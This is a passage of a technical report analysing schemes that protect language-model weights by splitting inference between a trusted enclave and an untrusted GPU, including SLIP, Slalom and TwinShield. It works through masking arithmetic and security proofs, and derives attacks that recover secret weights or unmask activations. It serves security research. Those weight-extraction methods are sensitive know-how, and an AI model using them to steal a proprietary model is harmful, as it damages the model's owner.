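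The leftover errors were too large for one product in each block of Llama-3.2-3B, the down projection, which uses the last matrix in the feed-forward part. Its input has 8,192 entries and needs far more noise than the inputs of the other products. The errors spread through the network and drastically changed its output. Double precision would have shrunk the error bound by a factor of about $2^{29}$, but it would have required much more memory and data transfer. Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore kept the down projection in the enclave, so the slow processor still has to compute one of the largest products in each block.

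### From fractions to field elements and back

To use a finite field, the owner turns fractions into integers with a fixed-point encoding,

$$\mathrm{FP}(x; l) = \mathrm{round}(2^l x),$$

where $l$ is the number of fractional bits. Slalom uses $l = 8$ for both weights and activations, and Bruhns and colleagues adopted the same scheme. With a weight of 0.3 and an activation of 1.5, it works as follows:

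1. The weight becomes $0.3 \times 256 = 76.8$, which rounds to 77. The activation becomes 384.
2. Their product is $77 \times 384 = 29{,}568$. It has 16 fractional bits, so it represents $29{,}568 / 65{,}536 \approx 0.4512$.
3. The trusted machine divides by 256 and rounds to 116, which has 8 fractional bits again and represents about 0.4531. The exact answer is 0.45.

A negative number $-a$ becomes $p - a$. With $p = 7$, the numbers 0 to 3 represent themselves, while 4, 5 and 6 represent $-3$, $-2$ and $-1$. After removing the mask, the trusted machine subtracts $p$ from any result above $(p-1)/2$.

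Without the rescaling in step 3, the number of fractional bits would grow to 16 after the first layer, 24 after the second and 32 after the third, which is too many for a 31-bit prime. Division inside the field can't be used to rescale. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because $2 \times 5 = 10 \equiv 3$. The trusted machine therefore removes the mask, converts the result to an ordinary number, rescales it, applies the nonlinear function and encodes the result for the next layer. (In purely cryptographic protocols no machine sees the unmasked value, and rescaling can introduce further small errors.) Jain and colleagues don't include rescaling in their protocol, so an implementation has to add it, and the integer model used for comparison has to round at the same points.

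Rounding the secret and exposed parts of a weight separately can also give a different result from rounding the whole weight. If both parts are $0.4/256$, each rounds to 0, but their sum rounds to $1/256$. It is simpler to leave the secret part unrounded, since the trusted machine multiplies by it locally, without a mask. The owner could instead round the whole matrix first and define the secret part as what remains after subtracting the rounded exposed part, but that remainder would generally no longer be a sum of a few column-times-row products, which is what keeps the trusted machine's work small.

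### When a sum wraps around

Lemma 2 in the SLIP paper is the basis for its claim of exactness. Refael and colleagues call the modulus $L$ and show that

$$W^D(a + r) - W^D r = W^D a \pmod L.$$

They conclude that the trusted machine recovers $W^D a$ itself as long as every entry is smaller than $L$ in absolute value. This is true if no entry is negative, but not if entries can have either sign. With $L = 7$, for example, 5 and $-2$ both meet the condition and both leave the remainder 5, so the trusted machine can't tell them apart. Signed entries must be smaller than $L/2$ in absolute value. This reduces the range by one bit and doesn't affect secrecy.

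The same part of the paper contains an error that does affect secrecy. In the masking step, Refael and colleagues reduce only the mask modulo $L$, not the sum of the activation and the mask. With $L = 7$, an activation of 5 and a mask of 6 would give the message 11, which reveals that the activation is at least 5. In their proofs they reduce the sum, and an implementation should too.

For a realistic example, take $p = 2^{31} - 1$, a layer with 4,096 inputs, and 8 fractional bits for both weights and activations. If the exposed weights are at most 1 in size, their encodings are at most $2^8$. Activations of up to 2 have encodings of up to $2^9$. A sum of 4,096 products is then at most

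$$2^{12} \times 2^8 \times 2^9 = 2^{29},$$

which is below the limit of $(p-1)/2 = 2^{30} - 1$. If activations can reach 64, their encodings can reach $2^{14}$ and the sum $2^{34}$, about sixteen times the limit.

A wrap-around causes a much larger error than rounding does. A true sum of $2^{30}$, which represents 16,384, would come out as roughly $-16{,}384$, which ReLU would turn into 0. The trusted machine would get no warning, because every number from 0 to $p-1$ represents a valid value.

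This matters for large language models because a few of their activations tend to be far larger than the rest. A few outliers are harmless here, since the sum reaches $2^{34}$ only if all 4,096 activations are at 64. Up to 132 activations can reach 64 and the sum will still fit if the others stay within 2.

Normalisation also helps prevent wrapping. Batan Arachchige and colleagues show that a normalised vector with $d$ entries has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for 4,096 entries. One entry can therefore reach 64 only if all the others are zero. The length limit also means that the absolute values of the entries add up to at most 4,096, so the encoded sum stays at about $2^{28}$ or less. The model's learned scale factors for the normalised values can enlarge this sum almost fourfold before it wraps.

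The down projection, which caused trouble for SpliTEE, has no normalisation directly before it. Its input comes from multiplying two branches together, so large values can multiply each other. This makes it the first place to check for wrap-around. The limit also has to hold for the exposed weights, which can be larger than the originals. In the two-by-two example of the naive split, one exposed weight was 4 where the original was 2.

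A prime above $2^{35}$ would remove the risk even if every activation reached 64, but field elements would no longer fit in the four bytes per activation that Refael and colleagues assume in their latency estimate. Alternatively, the owner could drop five of the 16 fractional bits in each product, which would make rounding coarser.

### Exact integers on a floating-point GPU

The untrusted GPU has to compute in the field without rounding, although its fast arithmetic is mostly floating-point. Tramèr and Boneh rely on floating-point formats representing whole numbers exactly up to $2^{24}$ in single precision and $2^{53}$ in double precision. Slalom's prime is $2^{24} - 3$, so every field element fits into a single-precision number. The product of two field elements can approach $2^{48}$, so it needs double precision. A GPU can add 32 such products exactly before it has to reduce the total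 modulo $p$.

The GPU can add many more terms before reducing modulo $p$ if it stores the weights as small signed integers instead of converting negative ones to large field elements. In the example with $p = 2^{31} - 1$, each masked activation is below $2^{31}$ and each weight is at most $2^8$ in size, so a sum of 4,096 products stays below $2^{51}$. The GPU can compute this sum exactly in double precision and reduce it once at the end. With a prime just above $2^{35}$, it would have to reduce about every thousand terms. Because nothing is rounded, every GPU gets the same answer regardless of the order of the additions.

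Tramèr and Boneh count double precision among the costs of masking. Without masks, the values in their networks are small enough for single precision.

### What rounding costs in practice

Worst-case bounds are of little use for predicting how rounding affects accuracy. In the example with activations of up to 2, rounding weights and activations could shift a layer's output by as much as 24. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is no more than about 0.16. The effect on a whole network has to be measured.

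Tramèr and Boneh did this for three image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the model's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which one of its top five guesses is right.

| Model | Top-1, original | Top-1, rounded | Top-5, original | Top-5, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| MobileNet | 70.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 89.5 |
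| ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 92.4 | 92.2 |

Accuracy drops slightly, by at most half a percentage point. The drop comes entirely from rounding, because the masks cancel exactly.

For transformers, reports of accuracy loss conflict. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators*, present TwinShield, which masks values in a prime field and divides the work between an enclave and a GPU. They say it speeds up inference without losing accuracy, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues put its accuracy loss from rounding at up to 1.9%.

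Batan Arachchige and colleagues also adapted Slalom's masking to language models and report that it substantially changed the generated text. Text generation is a harsher test than classification, because one changed token can alter everything after it. Their settings may also have made the result worse than necessary. They used the prime 10,485,767 and 8-bit encodings. If those are 8 fractional bits, as in Slalom, any sum above about 80 or below about -80 wraps around. In their speed comparison the GPU worked in single precision, which can't generally hold the product of a masked activation and an 8-bit weight exactly. If they also generated the text this way, some of the changes came from inexact arithmetic, which a larger prime and double precision would avoid.

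## Hiding intermediate values with one-time masks

Once weights and activations are encoded in a finite field, the trusted party can repair the naive split by adding a random mask $r$ to each activation vector $a$ before sending it. The untrusted party multiplies the masked vector by the exposed weights as before and returns $W^D(a + r)$. The trusted party then subtracts the cancellation term $W^D r$ to get $W^D a$. It can compute the cancellation term before the query arrives because the mask doesn't depend on the user's input.

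### Slalom's masks and their speed

Tramèr and Boneh used this method in Slalom to hide a client's data from a GPU. They rejected homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers, because it is so slow that the enclave would finish sooner by computing the product itself. With masking, the enclave does the slow step, multiplying masks by weights, ahead of time. Masking then takes only one addition per activation and one subtraction per result while the client waits. This suits a service whose requests arrive irregularly but need quick answers.

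In Slalom, the GPU holds every weight matrix in full. At each layer, the enclave masks the input, removes the mask's contribution from the GPU's result and applies the nonlinear function, so the GPU never receives an unmasked activation. The enclave and GPU must therefore exchange data at every layer. For VGG16, this totals more than 50 MB per image, which Tramèr and Boneh consider prohibitive unless both processors are in the same computer.

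On a desktop processor with SGX and an Nvidia Titan XP GPU, Slalom with masks was 13 times as fast as an enclave running the whole network for VGG16, and 5 times as fast for a variant of MobileNet, a network designed for weak devices. An unprotected GPU is more than 50 times as fast as the enclave, so much of the GPU's speed advantage is lost with masking.

Part of Slalom's gain on VGG16 comes from a weak baseline. The network takes up about 500 MB and the enclave had only 128 MB of protected memory, so the baseline kept swapping data in and out. With masks and checks on the GPU's answers, Slalom was 10.7 times as fast as the baseline inside the enclave. It was still 8.1 times as fast when the same processor ran both without an enclave, which removed the memory limit. These figures leave out the time to prepare the masks.

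SLIP uses the same arithmetic to protect the model's weights rather than the user's input. The untrusted party may see the input, but the activations must still be hidden, because it could work out a layer's weights from pairs of the layer's inputs and outputs. Unlike Slalom's enclave, the trusted party also multiplies the activations by the secret part of the weights and adds the result.

### One layer, step by step

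Take a single row of a layer and compute modulo 101. The secret row is $(5, 1)$ and the exposed row is $(2, 2)$, so the undivided row is $(7, 3)$. The activations are $(4, 6)$. The protocol of Refael and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Before the query, the trusted party draws the mask $(90, 50)$ and computes the cancellation term $2\cdot 90 + 2\cdot 50 = 280 \equiv 78$.
2. When the query reaches this layer, the trusted party adds the mask to the activations and sends $(94, 56)$.
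3. The untrusted party computes $2\cdot 94 + 2\cdot 56 = 300 \equiv 98$ and returns 98.
4. The trusted party subtracts the cancellation term and gets $98 - 78 = 20$, which is $2\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 6$.
5. It adds the secret part's product, $5\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 6 = 26$, and gets 46.
6. It applies the nonlinear function. ReLU leaves 46 unchanged, because the numbers from 1 to 50 represent positive values. The result goes into the next layer under a new mask.

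The undivided row also gives $7\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 6 = 46$. The untrusted party has seen 94 and 56 and computed 98 from them. The numbers 20, 26 and 46 never leave the trusted party.

In a full layer, the mask has one random entry for each input, and the cancellation term has one entry for each output. Some matrices share an input, such as the three that produce the queries, keys and values in a transformer's attention mechanism. For these, the trusted party can send one masked vector and prepare a separate cancellation term for each matrix. Preparing a cancellation term takes as many multiplications as the product the untrusted machine computes, so masking moves work earlier but doesn't remove it.

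### Why a masked value reveals nothing

Let $a$ be an activation, $v$ any possible message and $p$ the prime. Exactly one mask turns $a$ into $v$, namely $r = v - a \bmod p$. Since the trusted party draws all masks with equal probability,

$$\Pr[\,a + r = v \mid a\,] = \frac{1}{p}$$

for every $a$ and every $v$. The message is therefore uniform whatever the activation is, which also makes it independent of the activation. By Bayes' rule,

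$$\Pr[\,a \mid v\,] = \frac{\Pr[\,v \mid a\,]\,\Pr[a]}{\Pr[v]} = \frac{(1/p)\,\Pr[a]}{1/p} = \Pr[a],$$

so the attacker's beliefs about the activation are the same after seeing the message as before.

In the example, 94 could be an activation of 4 with the mask 90, an activation of 0 with the mask 94, or an activation of 95 with the mask 100. Suppose the attacker knows that ReLU sets half of this layer's activations to zero. After seeing 94, the attacker should still think there is a one-half probability that this activation is zero.

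For a vector with $d$ entries, the trusted party draws $d$ independent masks, so each possible message has probability $1/p^d$. If it instead used the same mask, say 90, for both entries of the activation vector $(4, 6)$, the message would be $(94, 96)$, and the attacker would learn that the second activation is larger by 2. The activations can be arbitrarily correlated, because the proof makes no assumption about their distribution.

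### The theorem for a whole network

Jain and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a chain of $L$ layers without attention. They state that the masking protocol is correct, and secure against an honest-but-curious untrusted party, for every input. Correctness follows layer by layer, because if $a_{i-1}$ is correct, the masks cancel and $a_i$ is correct too.

At the end of a query, the untrusted party has the input $x$, its exposed weights $\Theta_D$, the output $\Theta(x)$ and the masked inputs of layers 2 to $L$. The input of layer 1 is $x$, which needs no mask. The security argument uses a simulator that receives all of this except the masked inputs, which it replaces with uniformly random vectors.

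The fake record has exactly the same distribution as the real one. For a given model and input, the activations don't depend on the masks as long as the untrusted party returns correct products. Each masked vector is therefore uniform, and the masked vectors are independent of one another because the masks are. The untrusted party's answers add no information to the record, since it computes them from vectors and weights it already has.

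Refael and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger guarantee, that the untrusted party cannot steal the model, but they have to assume that the partition is safe. Jain and colleagues don't need that assumption because their theorem is only about messages.

Their proof holds only if, from the second layer on, the trusted party masks every vector it sends and applies every nonlinear function itself. Each vector also needs a fresh mask, which in a language model means a new one for every token at every layer. In SpliTEE, Batan Arachchige and colleagues use each precomputed noise vector for only one call, although their noise doesn't hide values perfectly. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that systems are open to attack if they make each mask by combining noise vectors from a small fixed set.

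The untrusted party must also answer honestly. If it adds 1 to one of its answers and the trusted party doesn't check, the error passes through the remaining layers to the output, where the attacker can see its effect. Black-box access doesn't allow such experiments inside the network, so Jain and colleagues' protocol for malicious attackers checks each answer.

### Where SLIP sends activations unmasked

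Theorem 1 doesn't cover the 2024 SLIP paper's end-to-end procedure, in which the trusted party sends activations unmasked whenever the next layer is not split. Refael and colleagues split only 10 of the 32 blocks in their latency estimate for Llama 2 and leave the others entirely to the untrusted party.

Suppose the row in the example belongs to a split layer with unsplit layers on both sides. The untrusted party computed the activations $(4, 6)$ itself, so the masked vector $(94, 56)$ hides nothing from it. Then the trusted party sends it the result, 46. On another query the activations are $(1, 2)$ and the result is 13. Writing the undivided row as $(w_1, w_2)$, the attacker has

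$$4w_1 + 6w_2 \equiv 46, \qquad w_1 + 2w_2 \equiv 13 \pmod{101}.$$

The solution is $w_1 = 7$ and $w_2 = 3$. Subtracting the exposed row $(2, 2)$ gives the secret row $(5, 1)$. The attacker followed the protocol throughout, and the masks did not prevent the attack.

Each prompt token supplies one activation vector, so for a layer with 4,096 inputs, 128 prompts of 32 tokens would be enough in the best case. With ReLU, the attacker needs roughly twice as many prompts if half the results are negative. Smooth functions such as SiLU don't prevent the attack either, because each positive output comes from exactly one input. Rounding makes the equations slightly inexact, but the attacker can average out the errors by collecting more equations.

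Refael and colleagues' security proof does not account for this leak. Their simulator replaces masked vectors with random ones and gets the final output from a black-box query, but it has no step for simulating the activations that the trusted party sends unmasked in the middle of the network.

When several consecutive layers are split, the attacker has to copy them together as a small network. Two consecutive ReLU layers have the same form as the networks with one hidden layer that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied through queries. Their attack requires choosing inputs freely, which only a malicious party can do here.

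Even without choosing activations, the attacker can record the inputs and outputs of the run of split layers and train a replacement on these pairs. In a model like Llama 2, each token provides 4,096 target numbers for training, whereas an ordinary query provides only the model's final output. The attacker can also start training from the exposed weights. Refael and colleagues tested whether training could restore a partly exposed model, but they trained on a public set of instructions and answers, so their results don't show how well the run would withstand this attack.

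Jain and colleagues split every layer in their 2025 protocol, but for experiments they refer to the 2024 paper, where only some layers are split. Theorem 1 therefore does not cover the partitions that Refael and colleagues tested.

### How much of the network needs masks

The proof would still work if some layers were not split, as long as they came first, because the untrusted party and the simulator can both compute those layers' activations from $x$ and the untrusted party's weights. After the first split layer, though, the trusted party must keep masking all the way to the output, even for layers that contain no secret weights. Refael and colleagues found that removing early blocks damaged a model most, and they recommend splitting the first and the later blocks, which would require masking almost the whole network.

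This rule protects only the messages. If only the last layer is split, the untrusted party can compute that layer's input itself and receives its output as the model's answer. From these it can solve for the layer's weights. This leak comes from the choice of partition, and Theorem 1's reasoning still holds because the attacker has used only permitted information.

Masking more layers increases traffic. For 32 tokens and 70 split layers, Refael and colleagues estimate that data transfer takes 71 of the total 222 milliseconds, but these figures don't match their formula. The formula gives 74 MB for the initial upload plus a vector of 4,096 four-byte numbers in each direction for every token and split layer, which takes about 3 seconds to transfer at the assumed 25 MB per second. They also count the network delay of 35 milliseconds only once, although the two machines must exchange messages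 70 times in sequence. Even if 35 milliseconds covers a full round trip, the delays add up to 2.45 seconds.

With masks on all 224 layers, the transfer would take about 9.4 seconds and the round-trip delays would add 7.8 seconds. Generating one token at a time makes the transfer small but does not shorten the delays. Processing together the matrices that share an input would reduce the 224 round trips to 128, but each new token would still require about 4.5 seconds of waiting. The fully masked protocol is therefore impractical for conversation over an ordinary internet connection. It is much better suited to a trusted processor in the same machine, the setup Slalom was designed for.

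### Attention multiplies two hidden values

Masking works for weight matrices because the trusted party knows them in advance. Attention also multiplies activations by other activations. From the matrix $X$ of token activations, a transformer computes queries $Q = XW_q$, keys $K = XW_k$ and values $V = XW_v$, and then

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of one query. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The trusted party can get $Q$, $K$ and $V$ with ordinary masks. The difficulty is $QK^T$, because both factors are secret and neither exists before the query arrives. If the trusted party masks both,

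$$(Q+R_Q)(K+R_K)^T = QK^T + R_QK^T + QR_K^T + R_QR_K^T,$$

and it can prepare only the last term in advance. Each of the two middle terms takes as many multiplications as $QK^T$ itself, so computing them would cost the trusted party twice the work it wanted to hand over.

The safe solution is for the trusted party to compute the attention products itself. The messages are then still masked inputs to weight matrices, so the simulator from Theorem 1 works unchanged. But the work of computing attention grows quadratically with the length of the text, as Zhou and colleagues point out. In a standard transformer block of width $d$, each token takes about $12d^2$ multiplications by weights, and the token at position $n$ takes a further $2nd$ for attention. With $d = 4{,}096$, attention adds about 2% at the 512th token and 17% at the 4,096th. At the 4,096th token, the trusted party is doing more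 than the 10% of the work that Jain and colleagues suggest as a limit.

Refael and colleagues present a "double step" protocol for attention heads in a diagram, without a separate proof. Their latency estimate treats Llama 2 as if it had no attention products. Jain and colleagues say their protocol applies to any layer made of a linear operation followed by a nonlinear one. That form includes the products with $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ but not $QK^T$, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover handing a transformer's attention to the untrusted machine.

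### TwinShield's disguised masks

Xue and colleagues designed TwinShield to hand over attention as well. In their measurements, once the GPU had taken over the products with weights, attention products and softmax took more than 60% of the running time. TwinShield has the GPU compute the troublesome middle terms too, by sending it disguised copies of the masks:

1. The enclave places the scaled masks $\alpha R_Q$ under the masked queries $Q + R_Q$, where $\alpha$ is a secret number, and shuffles all the rows.
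2. It does the same with the columns of $(K+R_K)^T$ and $\beta R_K^T$.
3. The GPU multiplies the two enlarged matrices, which takes four times the work of $QK^T$.
4. The enclave undoes the shuffling and has four products: $(Q+R_Q)(K+R_K)^T$, $\beta(Q+R_Q)R_K^T$, $\alpha R_Q(K+R_K)^T$ and $\alpha\beta R_QR_K^T$.
5. It divides out $\alpha$ and $\beta$, subtracts the second and third products from the first and adds the fourth. What remains is $QK^T$.

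The result is correct, but the queries are no longer perfectly hidden, because the GPU receives each mask twice. Suppose one row of $Q$ is $(4, 6)$, its mask is $(90, 50)$ and $\alpha = 3$, again modulo 101. The shuffled rows then include $(94, 56)$ and $(68, 49)$. Dividing the second by 3 gives $(90, 50)$, and subtracting that from the first gives $(4, 6)$. A simulator that drew all rows independently would not reproduce this relation.

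An attacker can find the matching rows by testing two rows at a time. There are $256 \times 255$ ordered pairs and 255 possible scaling factors, which makes 16.6 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could test them all in seconds. The right combination is recognizable because it gives small numbers, while wrong ones give numbers scattered over the whole field. Activations have to be small compared with the prime so that their products don't wrap around. Xue and colleagues argue that an attacker can't find the matching rows. They count the possible orders of 256 rows, include an 8-bit scaling factor and arrive at a security level of about 13,471 bits, though their formula actually gives about 1,692. Their count assumes that the attacker has to guess the whole order at once.

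Xue and colleagues suggest using a different scaling factor for each row and adding random rows for more security. Different factors don't help, because the attacker tests each pair separately. Doubling the number of rows only makes the search four times as long.

TwinShield also moves the exponentials in softmax to the GPU. They took 92.9% of softmax's running time in the enclave. The GPU receives $x - r$ and computes $e^{x-r}$, and the enclave multiplies the result by a precomputed $e^{r}$ to get $e^x$. This works for ordinary numbers, but a mask hides $x$ perfectly only if values wrap around. In a field of about $2^{24}$ elements with 8 fractional bits, one wrap-around shifts the exponent by 65,536, while double precision overflows above about $e^{709}$.

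Without wrapping, the masks must stay within a range of roughly 1,400 for both exponentials to be representable. Two possible scores that differ by 10 then produce messages with a statistical distance of at least 0.7%. This distance is small for one score, but a single attention head has 262,144 scores for a text of 512 tokens.

Xue and colleagues report that TwinShield runs private inference 4.9 to 7.7 times as fast as earlier methods. Part of that speed comes from sending attention products and exponentials to the untrusted machine under masks that don't hide them perfectly.

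## Whether the exposed weights determine the secret weights

Perfect masks hide the activations, but the attacker also has the exposed weights and can study them for months without sending a query. Masks don't prevent this, so SLIP protects a model only if its partition is safe. Refael and colleagues don't prove that it is, but they hypothesize that every large language model has a safe partition and support this with experiments.

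### What a safe partition is

The definition measures theft by how well the stolen copy performs, not by how many weights it shares with the original. A model's risk is its average loss on a task. A copy $M_1$ is an $\epsilon$-approximation of the original $M_2$ if

$$\mathrm{risk}(M_1) \le (1+\epsilon)\,\mathrm{risk}(M_2).$$

If the original has an average loss of 2.0 and the copy 2.1, then $\epsilon$ is 0.05. (The 2024 paper has $1-\epsilon$ here, which would require an imperfect copy to beat the original. Jain and colleagues corrected the sign.)

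Suppose two thieves have black-box access to the model, and one also has the exposed part $\Theta_D$. The partition is safe if the exposed weights give that thief little advantage. Formally, whenever some polynomial-time algorithm gives the thief with $\Theta_D$ an $\epsilon_1$-approximation, another polynomial-time algorithm must give the other thief an $\epsilon_2$-approximation, with $\epsilon_2$ close to $\epsilon_1$.

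A partition can be safe even if the model is easy to steal. A thief can recover all the weights of the linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ through queries, so even a partition that exposes every weight of this model is safe.

### Retraining also takes polynomial time

This definition's polynomial-time limit is too generous for large models. If the training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters $N$, training takes on the order of $N^2$ operations, which is polynomial. The thief without the exposed weights can therefore train a model from scratch, using public data or the original model's answers to queries.

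If the new model turns out about as good as the original, the owner could hand over every weight and the partition would still count as safe. Copying the weights takes minutes and retraining costs a hundred million dollars, but both run in polynomial time and produce similar models. This conclusion might not apply to an owner whose training data nobody else can match, since retraining would then give a worse model. But read literally, the definition also has the loophole that affected the security definition, because once the model is fixed, there is always a fast algorithm with the secret weights written into its code.

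Retraining has the opposite effect on a second property in the 2024 paper, called usefulness. It compares the original's risk with the risk of whatever a thief can build from the exposed part:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{risk}(\text{original})}{\mathrm{risk}(\text{reconstruction})}.$$

The owner wants $\kappa$ to stay well below 1 for every efficient thief. But a thief who successfully retrains the model gets $\kappa \approx 1$ under any partition, so no partition would be useful. Jain and colleagues kept safety as a requirement but not usefulness.

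Both SLIP papers suggest, in a footnote, calling an attacker efficient only if it uses significantly fewer resources, such as arithmetic operations, than retraining from scratch. This would rule out retraining, so handing over the whole model would no longer count as safe unless an efficient attacker could copy it using queries alone.

The footnote doesn't specify how much "significantly" is. Suppose retraining costs \$100 million, theft with the exposed weights costs \$1 million, and theft by queries alone costs \$40 million. If the limit is half the cost of retraining, both thieves are efficient and the partition passes, although the exposed weights saved the thief \$39 million. Comparing the two costs directly would be better. The requirement could be, for example, that the exposed weights save a thief at most 10% at every level of quality.

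That requirement is much closer to what an owner wants to know. The masking proof would still hold under it, because the proof's simulator only has to draw random numbers and make ordinary queries. But proving that a partition meets the requirement would take a lower bound on the work needed for every possible attack by query. Nobody knows how to prove such a bound for a realistic language model, so the evidence for SLIP's partition is experimental.

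### Splitting a matrix by singular values

SLIP chooses the secret part with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_j \sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{T}.$$

Each component is a column $u_j$ times a row $v_j^T$, scaled by a number $\sigma_j \ge 0$, its singular value. The vectors $u_j$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the $v_j$. An input that points along $v_j$ comes out along $u_j$, multiplied by $\sigma_j$. The components are in order of size, with the largest singular value first. For example,

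$$\begin{pmatrix} 36 & 2 \\ 23 & 36 \end{pmatrix} = 50\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} + 25\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In each split matrix, the trusted party keeps the top $k$ components and the untrusted party gets the sum of the rest. With $k = 1$, the example splits into

$$W^C = \begin{pmatrix} 24 & 18 \\ 32 & 24 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^D = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -16 \\ -9 & 12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

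Refael and colleagues chose this split because the singular values of important layers fall off roughly exponentially in the models they examined, so a few components make up much of the matrix. The choice also has support from a classical theorem, which shows that no other secret part made of $k$ components leaves a smaller remainder, measured by the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the secret component accounts for 80% of the sum of the original matrix's squared entries.

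They conclude that the split is optimal, but a small remainder can still be very informative. If an owner divided every weight by 1,000 before exposing it, the exposed matrix would have tiny entries, but a thief could recover the weights by multiplying it by 1,000. Jain and colleagues more cautiously call SVD a heuristic and allow any way of writing $W$ as a sum.

### What the experiments tested

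Refael and colleagues first measured how much removing the top components harms a model. In LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, they removed some of these components from one type of matrix, one block at a time, measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia, and averaged the results over all blocks. For at least a few types of matrix in each model, removing fewer than 10 components raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands.

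The model doesn't work without these components, but that only protects it from a thief who runs the exposed part unchanged. Averaging can also exaggerate how often the damage is severe. If 31 blocks stayed at a perplexity of 10 and one rose to 100,000, the average would be above 3,000.

The second experiment comes closer to testing safety. Refael and colleagues tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2 by training it for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They used LoRA, which leaves the given weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. They tested five partitions and a version of the model with random weights.

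All the exposed models performed at random level before the repair. Afterwards, the partitions that offloaded between 92% and 97.5% of the parameters remained robust, but repair became easier as more of the model was exposed. The configuration in the SLIP latency estimate, with 70 of 224 matrices split at $k = 50$, exposes about 99.2% of the parameters. That is above the range that remained robust, although Refael and colleagues describe this configuration as robust.

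LoRA suits this attack because each split matrix is missing exactly a low-rank addition. If the LoRA rank is at least $k$, a perfect repair exists, but training may not find it. The thief in this experiment was also weaker than the one in the definition, because it trained on public data instead of the original model's answers, although the definition allows queries. The version with random weights is an easy baseline, since a small low-rank addition can hardly turn a random network into a language model. A proper test of safety would compare the best attack that uses the exposed weights with the best attack that doesn't.

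### One secret component is too few

The exposed matrix also contains information about the secret weights, which this thief did not use. Refael and colleagues found it themselves for $k = 1$ and concluded in their Lemma 6 that an owner must hide more than one component.

Their argument uses the SVD of an $n$ by $n$ matrix, in which the vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are perpendicular to each other. The attacker can compute $u_2, \dots, u_n$ from the exposed part. The secret vector $u_1$ must be perpendicular to all of them, which gives $n-1$ equations for its $n$ entries. The solutions form a line, and since $u_1$ has length 1, the attacker knows it up to its sign.

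In the two-by-two example, the attacker can find $v_1$ by looking for a vector that the exposed matrix turns into zero. The equation $12z_1 - 16z_2 = 0$ gives $(0.8, 0.6)$. Doing the same with the columns gives $12y_1 - 9y_2 = 0$ and hence $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The secret part must therefore be a multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & 0.36 \\ 0.64 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the attacker lacks only the number 50.

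Refael and colleagues propose to find this number by subtracting the known singular values from the matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. This doesn't work because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which generally differ from the singular values. Here the trace of $W$ is 72, so the formula gives $72 - 25 = 47$. The attacker also doesn't know the trace of $W$. Still, their conclusion is reasonable, because an attacker who lacks a single number can try different values and compare the results with the real model's answers.

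### The same clue with many secret components

There seems to be no published attack on SLIP's SVD split, so the derivation below is this report's own. It uses only basic linear algebra. Suppose that $W$ is an $n$ by $n$ matrix of full rank, so all its singular values are positive, and that the attacker has $W^D$ exactly.

1. The exposed matrix turns $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and their combinations into zero, and no other vectors. These vectors form its null space. The attacker computes $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this space and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q$.
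2. The attacker does the same for the transposed matrix and gets a matrix $P$, whose columns span the same space as $u_1, \dots, u_k$.
3. Every secret $u_j$ is a combination of the columns of $P$, and every secret $v_j$ is a combination of the columns of $Q$. The secret part must therefore have the form
$$W^C = P M Q^{T}$$
for some $k$ by $k$ matrix $M$.

The attacker knows $P$ and $Q$, so only the $k^2$ entries of $M$ are unknown. Without $P$ and $Q$, the attacker would need $k(2n-k)$ numbers to specify a sum of $k$ components. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $k = 50$, knowing $P$ and $Q$ reduces the number of unknowns from 407,100 to 2,500.

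Of these 2,500 numbers, 50 are the missing singular values. The other 2,450 describe how the secret vectors are rotated within the two known spaces. A thief could perhaps guess the singular values by extending the exponential curve of the exposed ones, but this wouldn't help find the rotations. Hiding a single component works badly because with $k = 1$ there is nothing to rotate.

Refael and colleagues count differently. They claim in Corollary 6.1 that hiding $k$ components gives the attacker $k$ equations with $n$ unknowns, leaving $n-k+1$ degrees of freedom, or 4,047 in this case. But the equations come from the $n-k$ exposed vectors, so there are $n-k$ equations, not $k$. Their formula also implies that the attacker has less to find out when the owner hides more components.

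The attacker can also use the null spaces to find inputs for which the exposed matrix $W^D$ gives the same result as $W$. This holds for any input perpendicular to the columns of $Q$, and such inputs span 4,046 of the 4,096 dimensions. Zhou and colleagues describe the same weakness in schemes that hide weights by adding a low-rank mask, and call it a low-rank coverage gap.

The exposed weights reveal less about the secret weights when the matrix is rectangular rather than square. The feed-forward matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, with 8,192 rows and 3,072 columns, would still have a 50-dimensional null space on the input side. On the output side, the space perpendicular to the exposed matrix's outputs has 5,170 dimensions, because even the full matrix produces no outputs in 5,120 of them. The attacker would then have $5{,}170 \times 50 = 258{,}500$ unknowns instead of 560,700.

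### Rounding blurs the null spaces

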